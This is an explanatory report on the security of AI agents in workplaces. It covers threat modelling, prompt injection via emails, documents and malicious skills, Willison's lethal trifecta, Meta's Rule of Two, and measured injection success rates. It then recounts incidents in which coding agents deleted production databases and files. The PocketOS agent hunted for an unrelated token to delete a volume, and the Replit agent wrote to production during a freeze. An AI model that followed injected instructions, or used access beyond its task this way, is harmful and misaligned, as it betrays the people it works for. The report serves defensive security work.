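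If an agent has only its user's rights, those rights limit the damage it can do. That makes them worth listing, but the same limit applied before the agent was introduced. Risk also depends on how likely the damage is, which can change a great deal while the permissions stay the same. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which argues for letting agents act in people's accounts, doesn't treat the user's rights as a sufficient limit either. It calls for authorisation that is task-specific and revocable, with extra confirmation for high-risk actions.

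**Unused access.** People leave most of their permissions unused, but an agent may use more of them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. Employees sometimes use surplus permissions too, so removing those permissions reduces the risk from both employees and agents.

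**Speed and persistence.** A curious employee might open a few dozen personnel records in an afternoon, while an agent could read all of them in minutes and keep working after the employee has gone home. An agent that is denied access may also look for another route to the same result, where many people would ask the helpdesk. Scripts and malicious software were already fast and persistent, so this too is a difference of degree, but speed and persistence can defeat safeguards that depend on someone noticing in time.

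**Combinations of harmless permissions.** The bookkeeper is allowed to read the salary folder and send mail to outside addresses. Each permission is reasonable, but together they are enough to leak every salary in the company. Okta, which sells identity software, observes that the boundaries between applications limit the damage from a breach, because someone who steals a login for the sales system can't use it to open payroll. An agent connected to both systems removes that boundary.

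*Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that the standard ways of delegating access don't limit which permitted operations an agent may combine, or take account of what it has already done. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, adds that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss the power to approve. An agent that can't open a confidential file may still be able to grant someone else access to it.

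The bookkeeper could always have made the same combinations by hand, but an agent makes them with much less work. In Okta's example, an account manager's routine work takes 28 steps across five applications, and an agent can do it from one prompt. This is again a difference of degree, though probably the largest of the three on an office laptop, where so many applications are open at once.

**Steering by outsiders.** Outsiders can manipulate both employees and agents, but the manipulation differs in kind. Phishing works only if the employee decides to do something, such as open a link or make a payment. When an employee asks an agent to summarize an email, the email can lead the agent to take an action that nobody at the company chose.

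Wei and Xiong trace the problem to an assumption behind sixty years of access control, that code the user trusts determines which requests a program can make. An agent writes its own requests, partly based on text that outsiders can edit. A request under the bookkeeper's login used to be fairly good evidence that it came from the bookkeeper or from a program built for the purpose. The "no new privilege" argument depends on that evidence, because a company trusts its employees' decisions as well as their passwords. How often outsiders manage to manipulate an agent varies with the agent and what it reads. A well-defended agent may be harder to fool than a tired employee, but the login no longer shows whose decision the company is relying on.

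Access rules usually allow more than companies want. A payroll clerk can open anyone's salary record, and the company relies on the clerk's discretion to open only the ones the work requires. As Wei and Xiong point out, permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes the result of this gap as an action that the system's permissions formally authorise but that violates the organisation's intent.

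Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that much real-world authorisation was never written into software and existed only in the judgement of the person handling the request. Its example is Meta's support assistant, which attackers used to take over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts. They asked the assistant to attach their email addresses to other people's accounts, then requested password resets. In Stack Overflow's view, a support worker would have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused.

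The example is weaker than it looks because the immediate cause was an ordinary software fault. Meta's system was supposed to check that the address belonged to the account, and the check didn't run. Attackers also talk human support workers into resetting passwords. Current models do refuse some requests that look wrong, so Stack Overflow goes too far in saying that discretion vanishes.

Despite these objections, an agent differs from a script or an employee in kind as well as in scale. An ordinary script does only what a developer decided in advance. An employee makes open-ended choices, but knows the company and is accountable for them. An agent makes open-ended choices without that knowledge or accountability, and access rules were not written for that combination or its scale.

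Stack Overflow recommends asking, before connecting an agent to anything important, what the person in that job used to check. The bookkeeper might have checked whether an invoice matched an order, whether the amount was normal for that supplier, and whether a change of bank details really came from the supplier. The accounting system may not enforce any of these checks.

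## Writing the threat model: who can steer the agent, and by what route

An inventory of the bookkeeper's laptop shows what an agent could do there, and a threat model adds who might get the agent to do it and how. OpenAI, which sells agents, recommends in its guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tracing each path by which an input the business has little reason to trust could lead to an action with serious consequences, then finding what would stop that action if the agent went wrong.

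Five questions are enough to describe a path:

- Who steers the agent?
- How do they reach it?
- Whose authority does it use for them?
- How does data get out, or damage get done?
- What trace would an investigator find afterwards?

OpenAI adds the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision. The bookkeeper's agent can't release a payment without the code from the bookkeeper's phone, but it can email the salary folder to a stranger, so sending the salary folder belongs in the threat model.

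The writer also has to decide how far to trust the model. Goel assumes agents are "benign but fallible", meaning they try to follow instructions but make mistakes and can be misled. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted, so their protections have to hold whatever it outputs. Their assumption is better for choosing controls, because a control that works only when the model behaves well adds little protection. Both threat models assume the attacker has no direct access to the machine, so neither covers malicious software already running on the laptop.

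### Content the agent reads

Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to steer it by prompt injection. If the agent reads the bookkeeper's email, that includes everyone who knows the bookkeeper's address. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email containing instructions to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. The agent would use the user's own access to the mailbox, and the deletion would remove part of the evidence.

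Phishing is the older counterpart of prompt injection, and some defences work against both, such as filtering mail from unknown senders. But a phishing email has to convince a person, while an injected instruction can be hidden in white text or document fields that only the agent reads. Employees who spot a phishing email can report it to the security team. An agent that ignores an injected instruction may finish its task without mentioning it, so nobody is alerted and the attacker can try again.

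The instruction can ask for something that looks like ordinary work. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the repository contains text instructing it to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The harm comes later, when other people run the code.

### Skills, tools and extensions

The publisher of a skill or tool can steer every agent that uses it. Pirch and colleagues note that marketplaces offer over a million skills for OpenClaw and similar agents, and that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. A malicious skill can also replace a trusted tool with an altered copy. The agent then calls the copy under the original tool's name, and that name appears in the log.

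Most of the risk may come from skills that are useful but do too much. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. Its software compared each skill's actions with its stated purpose and flagged 8,328 skills. It then generated plausible user tasks for each flagged skill and ran them with and without the suspicious action. The study counted a skill as over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorise the action or the task still succeeded without it. That left 6,590 skills, just under 10% of the 68,312.

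One example, "deep-work", records and charts periods of concentrated work. It also tells the agent to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram, along with network settings and the history of typed commands. A careless developer can publish something similar by accident, so the 10% is not a count of malicious skills. An action also counts as excessive if one task doesn't need it, even if another does.

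Browser extensions are the nearest older equivalent. They too come from strangers, update themselves and work inside the user's logged-in sessions. Christodorescu and colleagues compare skills and tool descriptions with the scripts that web pages load from other sites. Browsers record where each script came from and limit which data it can read. Agents cannot reliably do the same for instructions, so a sentence from a weather skill can influence what the agent does with the mailbox.

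### Other software that calls the agent

A program running under the bookkeeper's account can often start the agent or send it a request. Malware in that position can already read the bookkeeper's files, but through the agent it may also be able to use online services whose tokens it can't read, and approvals that the bookkeeper has already given. The agent can also search thousands of documents for anything valuable in response to one sentence, so the attacker doesn't have to write code for each application. An investigator may mistake the attack for normal use of an approved agent unless the laptop records which program started the agent.

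Goel's in-house assistant creates a similar problem. Someone who steals an employee's login can ask it for material that the employee could not open themselves, which makes the theft of a junior account much more serious.

Harmless calling software can also let a stranger steer the agent. Pirch and colleagues explain that agents may start work in response to a timer or an automatic message from another service, as well as a user's request. Suppose a company uses a script to pass each entry from its website's contact form to an agent as a new request. A stranger who fills in the form can then give the agent instructions in the user's place, without having to hide them in a document.

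### Agents that employees install without approval

Employees have long installed software that the IT department didn't know about, and storing work files in personal cloud accounts raised similar concerns. An unapproved agent poses a greater risk because it needs working logins to be useful. The employee who steers it usually means no harm, but the agent is vulnerable to injected content and malicious skills, and nobody has configured any protection against them.

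OpenClaw spread quickly after its release in November 2025. By May 2026, more than 360,000 GitHub users had starred it, though a star is closer to a bookmark than an installation. Pirch and colleagues also count over 100 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) since the release, including five critical and 41 high-severity ones. Popular projects attract more people looking for flaws, so the count doesn't prove that OpenClaw is less secure than its rivals. But an employee who installed a copy in the winter and never updated it is running software with published flaws.

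Data may also leave the company without an attack. OpenAI notes that even when the agent's software runs on a local machine, the user's requests and the results of tool calls may go to the company that hosts the model. A contract can cover this for an approved agent. Logs may also be missing or incomplete, since Pirch and colleagues found no system logging in three of the four agents they examined and only partial logging in the fourth.

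### The user and the agent's own judgement

An employee can misuse an agent, for example to collect every colleague's salary or copy the customer list before leaving for a competitor. Companies already plan for insiders like this, but an agent does the searching and copying for the employee. The employee can also blame the agent, which is hard to disprove if the log contains only the account name. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping evidence that connects the person who started a task to the agent, the action and its result.

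An agent can also do damage when nobody is misdirecting it. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and amount may be within the limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably recognise a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop because it has no rule for renewals.

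An agent's mistakes resemble operator error, such as a tired administrator deleting the wrong folder. Training and clear screens reduce operator error because people tend to repeat the same mistakes. But an agent can also go wrong through a series of reasonable-looking steps that nobody thought to forbid. Each action in the log is valid, so an investigator has to compare the log with the original request to see that anything went wrong.

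### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let an outsider steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by reading the private data and sending it out. Removing any one of the three features prevents the theft.

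The outward channel is easy to overlook. An agent that can't send email may still be able to open a web page, load an image or show the user a link, and the web address in each case can carry stolen text. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such attacks, and says that vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel. A user who connects tools from several sources can recreate the combination, and no single vendor can then fix it.

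Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. An agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (create, alter or delete something) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must have supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant. It could read only mail from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

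Meta's rule differs from the trifecta mainly in C, which also covers changes of state such as deletion. If an email tells the bookkeeper's agent to delete the shared invoices folder, the attack needs no outward channel, so blocking every route for stolen data doesn't prevent it. But the rule works only if the company interprets B broadly. An agent that can't read anything confidential but can cancel meetings and close support tickets might be classed as having only A and C, even though a stranger's email could make it disrupt a day's work. It is safer to treat anything the company would mind losing as sensitive.

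The limit to one session also leaves a gap, because many agents keep notes between sessions, and Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious text can get into those notes. An agent could read a hostile web page on Monday, save an instruction from it, and follow that instruction on Tuesday in a session that appears to have no untrusted input. Meta also allows an agent's abilities to change during a session. For example, the agent can browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text it read is still in the model's context after the change, so the agent also has to lose the ability to change or delete anything in those systems.

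Even an agent that can only read and report can cause a loss. If an injected instruction puts false bank details into a supplier summary, the bookkeeper may copy them into the accounting system. This could cost as much as a direct theft, although Meta counts misinformation among the less serious outcomes of prompt injection. Meta also acknowledges that people may approve actions without reading them, and that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excess privileges. A coding agent that reads only trusted material can satisfy the rule and still delete a production database. Neither test addresses an employee who deliberately misuses an agent.

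### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers report prompt-injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety. For its July 2026 card, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15.

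Opus 5 did even better in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, a large improvement. That result is still statistically compatible with up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable.

How an attack reaches a model can affect how often it succeeds. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat but 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The 3.77% figure is the relevant one for an office assistant, which mostly faces hidden attacks.

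An attack's chance of success also depends on the kind of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. Its successor, Opus 4.8, was tested on coding against an attacker that adapted to its responses. According to VentureBeat, 7.03% of those attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with Anthropic's added safeguards. In Anthropic's browser tests of the older Opus 4.5, improved safeguards reduced the success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get these safeguards, so it should check which configuration a published figure describes.

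A small test without defences can give a very different result. In one such test, Goel's GPT-5.1 agent followed instructions planted in repository files in nine of ten runs.

Models also change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the models' card, which has its own prompt-injection section. The Opus 5 figures are therefore a guide to what a strong model from the summer of 2026 could resist, and a company should look up the card for the model it uses.

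**Many attempts.** Low success rates add up because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 5, with *p* = 0.2% and *n* = 15, this gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%, while the measured rate was 2.0%. The gap between the calculated and measured rates is much wider in some other tests. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from another Gray Swan benchmark, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

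| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |

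The formula predicts too many successes because the attempts aren't independent. Suppose an attack always works on a model in five scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 95. In a randomly chosen scenario, the attacker has a 5% chance of success whether they try once or a hundred times. Real models are somewhere between this and full independence. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who repeats the same list of attacks, so the formula isn't a reliable upper limit either.

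Suppose a criminal sends one malicious email to each of a company's 500 employees, and every employee's agent reads it. At a 0.2% success rate per attempt, the company should expect one success on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If the emails are identical and the agents all respond the same way, there is a 0.2% chance that the attack works on all 500 and otherwise it works on none. The average is still one success, but this case could expose every mailbox in one morning. A company that gives everyone the same agent runs this risk because the agents share the same weaknesses, whereas employees differ in what they fall for.

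These calculations use a benchmark's rate for attacks that specialists wrote. Most criminals' emails will probably be less effective, and an attack targeted at one company could be more effective. Because the attacker chooses which attacks to send, an average can't show how safe a system is against the best attack. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if an access check works 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. Willison is similarly suspicious of filters advertised as stopping 95% of attacks.

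### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published its top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list classifies risks by what goes wrong, so one attack can fall into several categories. The first three categories are "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01), in which hidden instructions redirect an agent; "Tool Misuse" (ASI02), the harmful use of legitimate tools; and ASI03, the abuse of identities and privileges, such as leaked credentials that take an agent beyond its intended scope. In its launch post, OWASP (2025) links these three to incidents that had already happened.

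If an email makes the bookkeeper's agent send out the salary folder, that is goal hijack. It is also tool misuse, because the agent uses its ordinary mail tool, and privilege abuse if the agent never needed the salary folder. Malicious skills come under the list's supply-chain category (ASI04). Software that calls the agent, and employees who misuse it, fit best under privilege abuse (ASI03). An agent's misjudgement can be tool misuse or, if the agent persistently acts outside its limits, "Rogue Agents" (ASI10).

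The list has no separate category for agents installed without approval, because it describes failures in an application, not how the application got onto the laptop. It is useful for checking that a threat model hasn't missed a type of failure and for comparing suppliers' documents, but it doesn't identify who could cause the failure at a particular company.

### A threat table for an office assistant

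The table below answers the five questions for a hypothetical assistant on the bookkeeper's laptop. The assistant can read and send mail, open and change files, and use the logged-in browser.

| Route | Who steers | How they reach the agent | Authority used | How data or damage gets out | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Anyone who can send mail, share a file or edit a page the agent opens | Instructions in the text, sometimes hidden | The bookkeeper's mail, files and sessions | Sent mail, web addresses and forms; deleted files; false bank details in a summary | The message or file, unless the agent deletes it; actions in the bookkeeper's name |
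| Skills and tools | The publisher, or someone who takes over the publisher's account | Instructions, code or an update | The same, plus the tool's own tokens | A direct connection to the publisher's server | The installed version; network records |
| Other software | The author of malware or of a careless script | A request that appears to come from the user | The agent's connections and existing approvals | The same channels as for content | The program that started the agent, if the laptop records it |
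| Unapproved agent | The bookkeeper, and outsiders through content and skills | The bookkeeper installs it and logs it in | Whatever the bookkeeper connects | Normal traffic to the model's host, and the channels above | An unfamiliar program or connected app; possibly no log of actions |
| User misuse | The bookkeeper | An ordinary request | The bookkeeper's own | Colleagues' records, on screen or in a file | The request, if the company keeps the agent's history |
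| Misjudgement | Nobody | An ambiguous request or a misleading document | The bookkeeper's own | An overwritten file, or mail to the wrong person | Valid actions that don't match the request |

This assistant has all three parts of the lethal trifecta as soon as someone installs it, and under Meta's rule it shouldn't work unsupervised. The table also shows where one control would help with several routes. For example, a limit on new mail recipients would hinder theft through content, other software and misuse, and would catch some misdirected mail. It would not prevent file deletion or stop a skill from connecting directly to its publisher's server.

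OpenAI recommends giving each serious effect an owner and recording what should trigger a new review. Adding a tool should trigger one, because it can change several rows at once. If the bookkeeper connects a calendar, for example, everyone who can send a meeting invitation can then put text in front of the agent.

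## Incidents in which an agent did damage without an attacker

The last row of the threat table covers damage that nobody intended. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted the production database (the live one that customers were using) at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. The company's founder and its hosting provider each published an account, and the two accounts agree on most of the facts but not on who was to blame.

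### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it came across credentials that didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the storage space that holds a database's files) at Railway, the company's host.

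The agent needed a token to delete the volume. It searched for one, found it in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs operate the service. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. In nine seconds, this erased the production database stored on the volume, along with its backups.

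Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", which makes it Friday 24 April. A news report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which people reach a service. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in Railway's post about the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token had account scope, which covers everything the user can reach on Railway. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known this. The agent could therefore have deleted the production database for as long as it had access to that file, although nobody had connected the agent to production.

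On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

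Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News). Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab said the deletion had also carried over to the customer's ordinary backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard.

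### What Railway changed

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well. Railway's *Changelog #0288* explains that this stops a runaway script or agent from wiping out data with one request. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, and a volume deleted at 6 p.m. on a Friday is permanently deleted by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

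Abdelwahab also describes the four levels of access that Railway offers:

- **Account tokens** cover everything in the user's account, across every workspace the user belongs to.
- **Workspace tokens** cover one workspace, such as a team's.
- **Project tokens** cover one project and can be limited to one environment, such as staging.
- **OAuth** gives an outside application a delegated token with only the permissions that the user has granted.

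Crane complained that every Railway token had full authority and that users couldn't limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that the right scope existed but the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. A project token for staging could not have accessed production. But the first three levels limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit such a token to managing domains. If PocketOS needed the token for domains in production, a narrower token might still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume.

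Railway also promotes its MCP server as a safer route for agents. The user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, the tokens expire quickly, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. An agent could still use a token it found elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that these limits mean an agent can't "go rogue" is too strong.

### The dispute over fault

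Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules to the project. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken every principle it had been given. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes such an explanation after the event and the text needn't match whatever produced the action. The agent also quoted a rule it had been given, but that rule was about Git, which developers use to track changes to code, and didn't mention databases.

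The reply does support Crane's broader point that written instructions are advisory. Crane also rejects the objection that he should have bought a better model, since he was using the one he considered the best on the market. Three months later, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the newer Claude Opus 5 had confused production with a test environment and destroyed a database.

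Cooper said the cause was a "rogue customer AI" that a customer had given a token with full permissions. That account puts most of the responsibility on PocketOS, which had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read and had no recent backup outside Railway. But Cooper said the agent had used an old part of the API that lacked the delay, and Abdelwahab conceded that the token page had steered users towards more access than they needed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic appeared to have made a statement.

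The backup design is the hardest part to defend. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane cites, wiping a volume deleted all its backups. Such backups are useful after a bad software update but not after the volume is deleted. PocketOS could have discovered this by reading the documentation or testing a restore. Railway could have prevented the problem for every customer at once, which is a good reason to give it more of the blame.

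The best single way to prevent the damage would have been to limit the token to managing domains. An O'Reilly article discusses two alternatives. Confining the agent to part of the file system would have helped, but it would have made the agent somewhat less useful. Making the agent ask a person before deleting data would have been less reliable, because an agent that finds a broad token can delete data without asking.

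A tired developer could also have mistaken production for staging, but would probably have deleted the volume in the dashboard and had 48 hours to undo the mistake. Few developers would search unrelated files for a token and write an API request by hand to solve a problem in staging. The access was already excessive before the agent was used, and Railway had put its best protection in the dashboard, where people normally make such changes.

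### Alexey Grigorev's course site

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost a live website in an accident that he watched happen and could have stopped. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He describes the loss in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his cloud resources with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. The agent advised him to set up the new site separately, but he added it to the course site's configuration to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

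Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform acted as if the course site didn't exist and began to create everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop. The agent unpacked it, replacing the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course site. It then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything in the state file, because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev hadn't noticed that the state file had been replaced, and he let the agent go ahead.

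The command deleted the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work. AWS also deleted the database's automatic backups. AWS's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later, after he had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

The set-up mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) calls the root cause, explains the duplicates, but Terraform couldn't have deleted the course site with an empty state file. The deletion also required the agent to swap the state file and Grigorev to accept the "destroy" command. A separate configuration for the new site, as the agent had advised, would probably have prevented the whole sequence of events. Deletion protection, an AWS setting that blocks the deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off, would have saved the database even after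 the swap.

Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he still didn't blame the agent, but said he wouldn't have made this mistake by hand, because he knows what happens if you unpack a production state file and then run "destroy". He teaches Terraform, so this is believable. Another engineer with the same rights could easily have made the mistake, particularly if one person had copied the file and another had run the command. Grigorev and the agent were in a similar position, because each knew only part of what the other had done.

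He had also been running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests. Right after the incident, he stopped letting it run Terraform commands. By the time of the interview, he had separated the two projects, but kept them in one AWS account because a second seemed too much work for one person. He had also turned on deletion protection and started exporting a nightly backup that doesn't depend on the database or Terraform.

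### The Replit deletion of 2025

In an earlier case, an instruction failed to protect a database. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing the agent on Replit, a platform for building applications. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent changed the live system without authorisation and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system.

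The freeze, whatever it consisted of, hadn't removed the agent's permission to write to the database. Making the production database read-only for the agent would have enforced the freeze. A human developer might also break a freeze by forgetting about it or running a command in the wrong window. But a developer who had just been told not to proceed without approval would have had a strong reason to stop, because they could lose their job for ignoring the order.

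The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned no results. Like the PocketOS confession, this explanation is text a model generated in response to questions, so investigators should rely on the record of commands instead.

### Lost files on ordinary computers

These three losses involved developers and databases, but an agent with access to just a folder can cause similar trouble in an office. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the incident to 4 November 2026.

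The agent deleted the files while Baude was at lunch, according to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026). He came back to a message saying that the deletion was accidental and that nobody could restore the files. But he had kept them in Dropbox, a service that synchronises folders and stores earlier versions, and he recovered them from there.

Cross points out that neither the model nor the way it had access to the files is public, so the exact fault is unknown. The task required changes to only one set of notes, but the agent could also delete other documents. Giving it access only to a folder containing a copy of the notes would have protected the syllabus. A human assistant could also have deleted the wrong file. But when people delete a file in the usual way, Windows and macOS normally move it to a recycle bin or trash folder, while a file deleted by a shell command normally disappears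 at once.

Careful instructions may not prevent damage if a folder leads somewhere unexpected. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer who reported in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. Cross adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. The copy apparently contained a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, so the agent reached the originals through it. The story comes from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, and nobody has verified it. But the mechanism is plausible, and a person could make the same mistake. A copy without junctions, or read-only access to the originals, would have prevented the loss.

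Other reports describe the same pattern, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, in which an agent mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and erased it. We can't tell from these cases how often agents destroy files, because people publicise disasters and rarely mention it when an agent tidies a folder correctly.

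PocketOS, Grigorev and Baude all recovered their data from copies that another company held and the agent couldn't delete. Such copies don't always exist. Antipov reports that backups saved only part of the data in the July case. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that in October an agent with access to a production server erased a finished television season, which now can't air.

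The table compares the permission each agent had with the permission its task needed. The missing barrier is a control that would have worked despite the agent's mistake.

| Case | Permission held | Permission needed | Missing barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Everything in the Railway account, through a token it found | Changes to the staging environment | A token that could only manage domains |
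| Grigorev | Creating and deleting resources for both sites | Creating the new site and removing the duplicates | Deletion protection on the course database |
| Replit | Writing to the production database | No changes during the freeze | Read-only access to production |
| Baude | Deleting the syllabus and other notes | Editing one set of notes | A separate folder containing only a copy of those notes |
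| 48,218 files (unverified) | Deleting the original project | Editing the test copy | Read-only access to the originals |

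## Incidents in which an attacker used someone's agent

Some reports of hijacked agents describe attacks on real victims, but many describe demonstrations, in which researchers attack their own accounts to prove that a method works. A demonstration shows that a product had a weakness, but not whether criminals ever used it. The headings below label each case as an attack or a demonstration.

The best-documented attack hit users of Nx, a free tool for building and testing large software projects. People often call the attack "s1ngularity", after the name of the repositories where the attackers published what they stole.

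### The Nx compromise (attack, August 2025)

Developers install Nx about six million times a week from npm, a public registry of software packages. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), Nx's own account, describes how the attackers got the token for publishing new versions there. A workflow in Nx's GitHub repository checked the titles of proposed changes and passed each one to the shell without making it safe first. The attackers proposed a change with commands in its title, and the workflow ran them. Workflows in the repository still had write access, GitHub's old default, so the attackers could then make the publishing workflow run their own script, which copied the token.

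On 26 August the attackers published altered versions of several Nx packages, which stayed on npm for four hours. An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it, so developers who installed or updated Nx in that time ran the attackers' script under their own accounts. Some developers ran it without installing or updating Nx themselves. Semgrep's *NX Compromised to Steal Wallets and Credentials* explains that the code editor extension Nx Console fetched the latest version of Nx when it started, so opening the editor could be enough.

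The script took GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, settings files containing secrets, and cryptocurrency wallets, according to Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. It then used GitHub's command-line program, where the developer was already logged in, to create a public repository in the developer's account and upload the stolen data there. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attackers chose this method to avoid running a server that investigators could trace.

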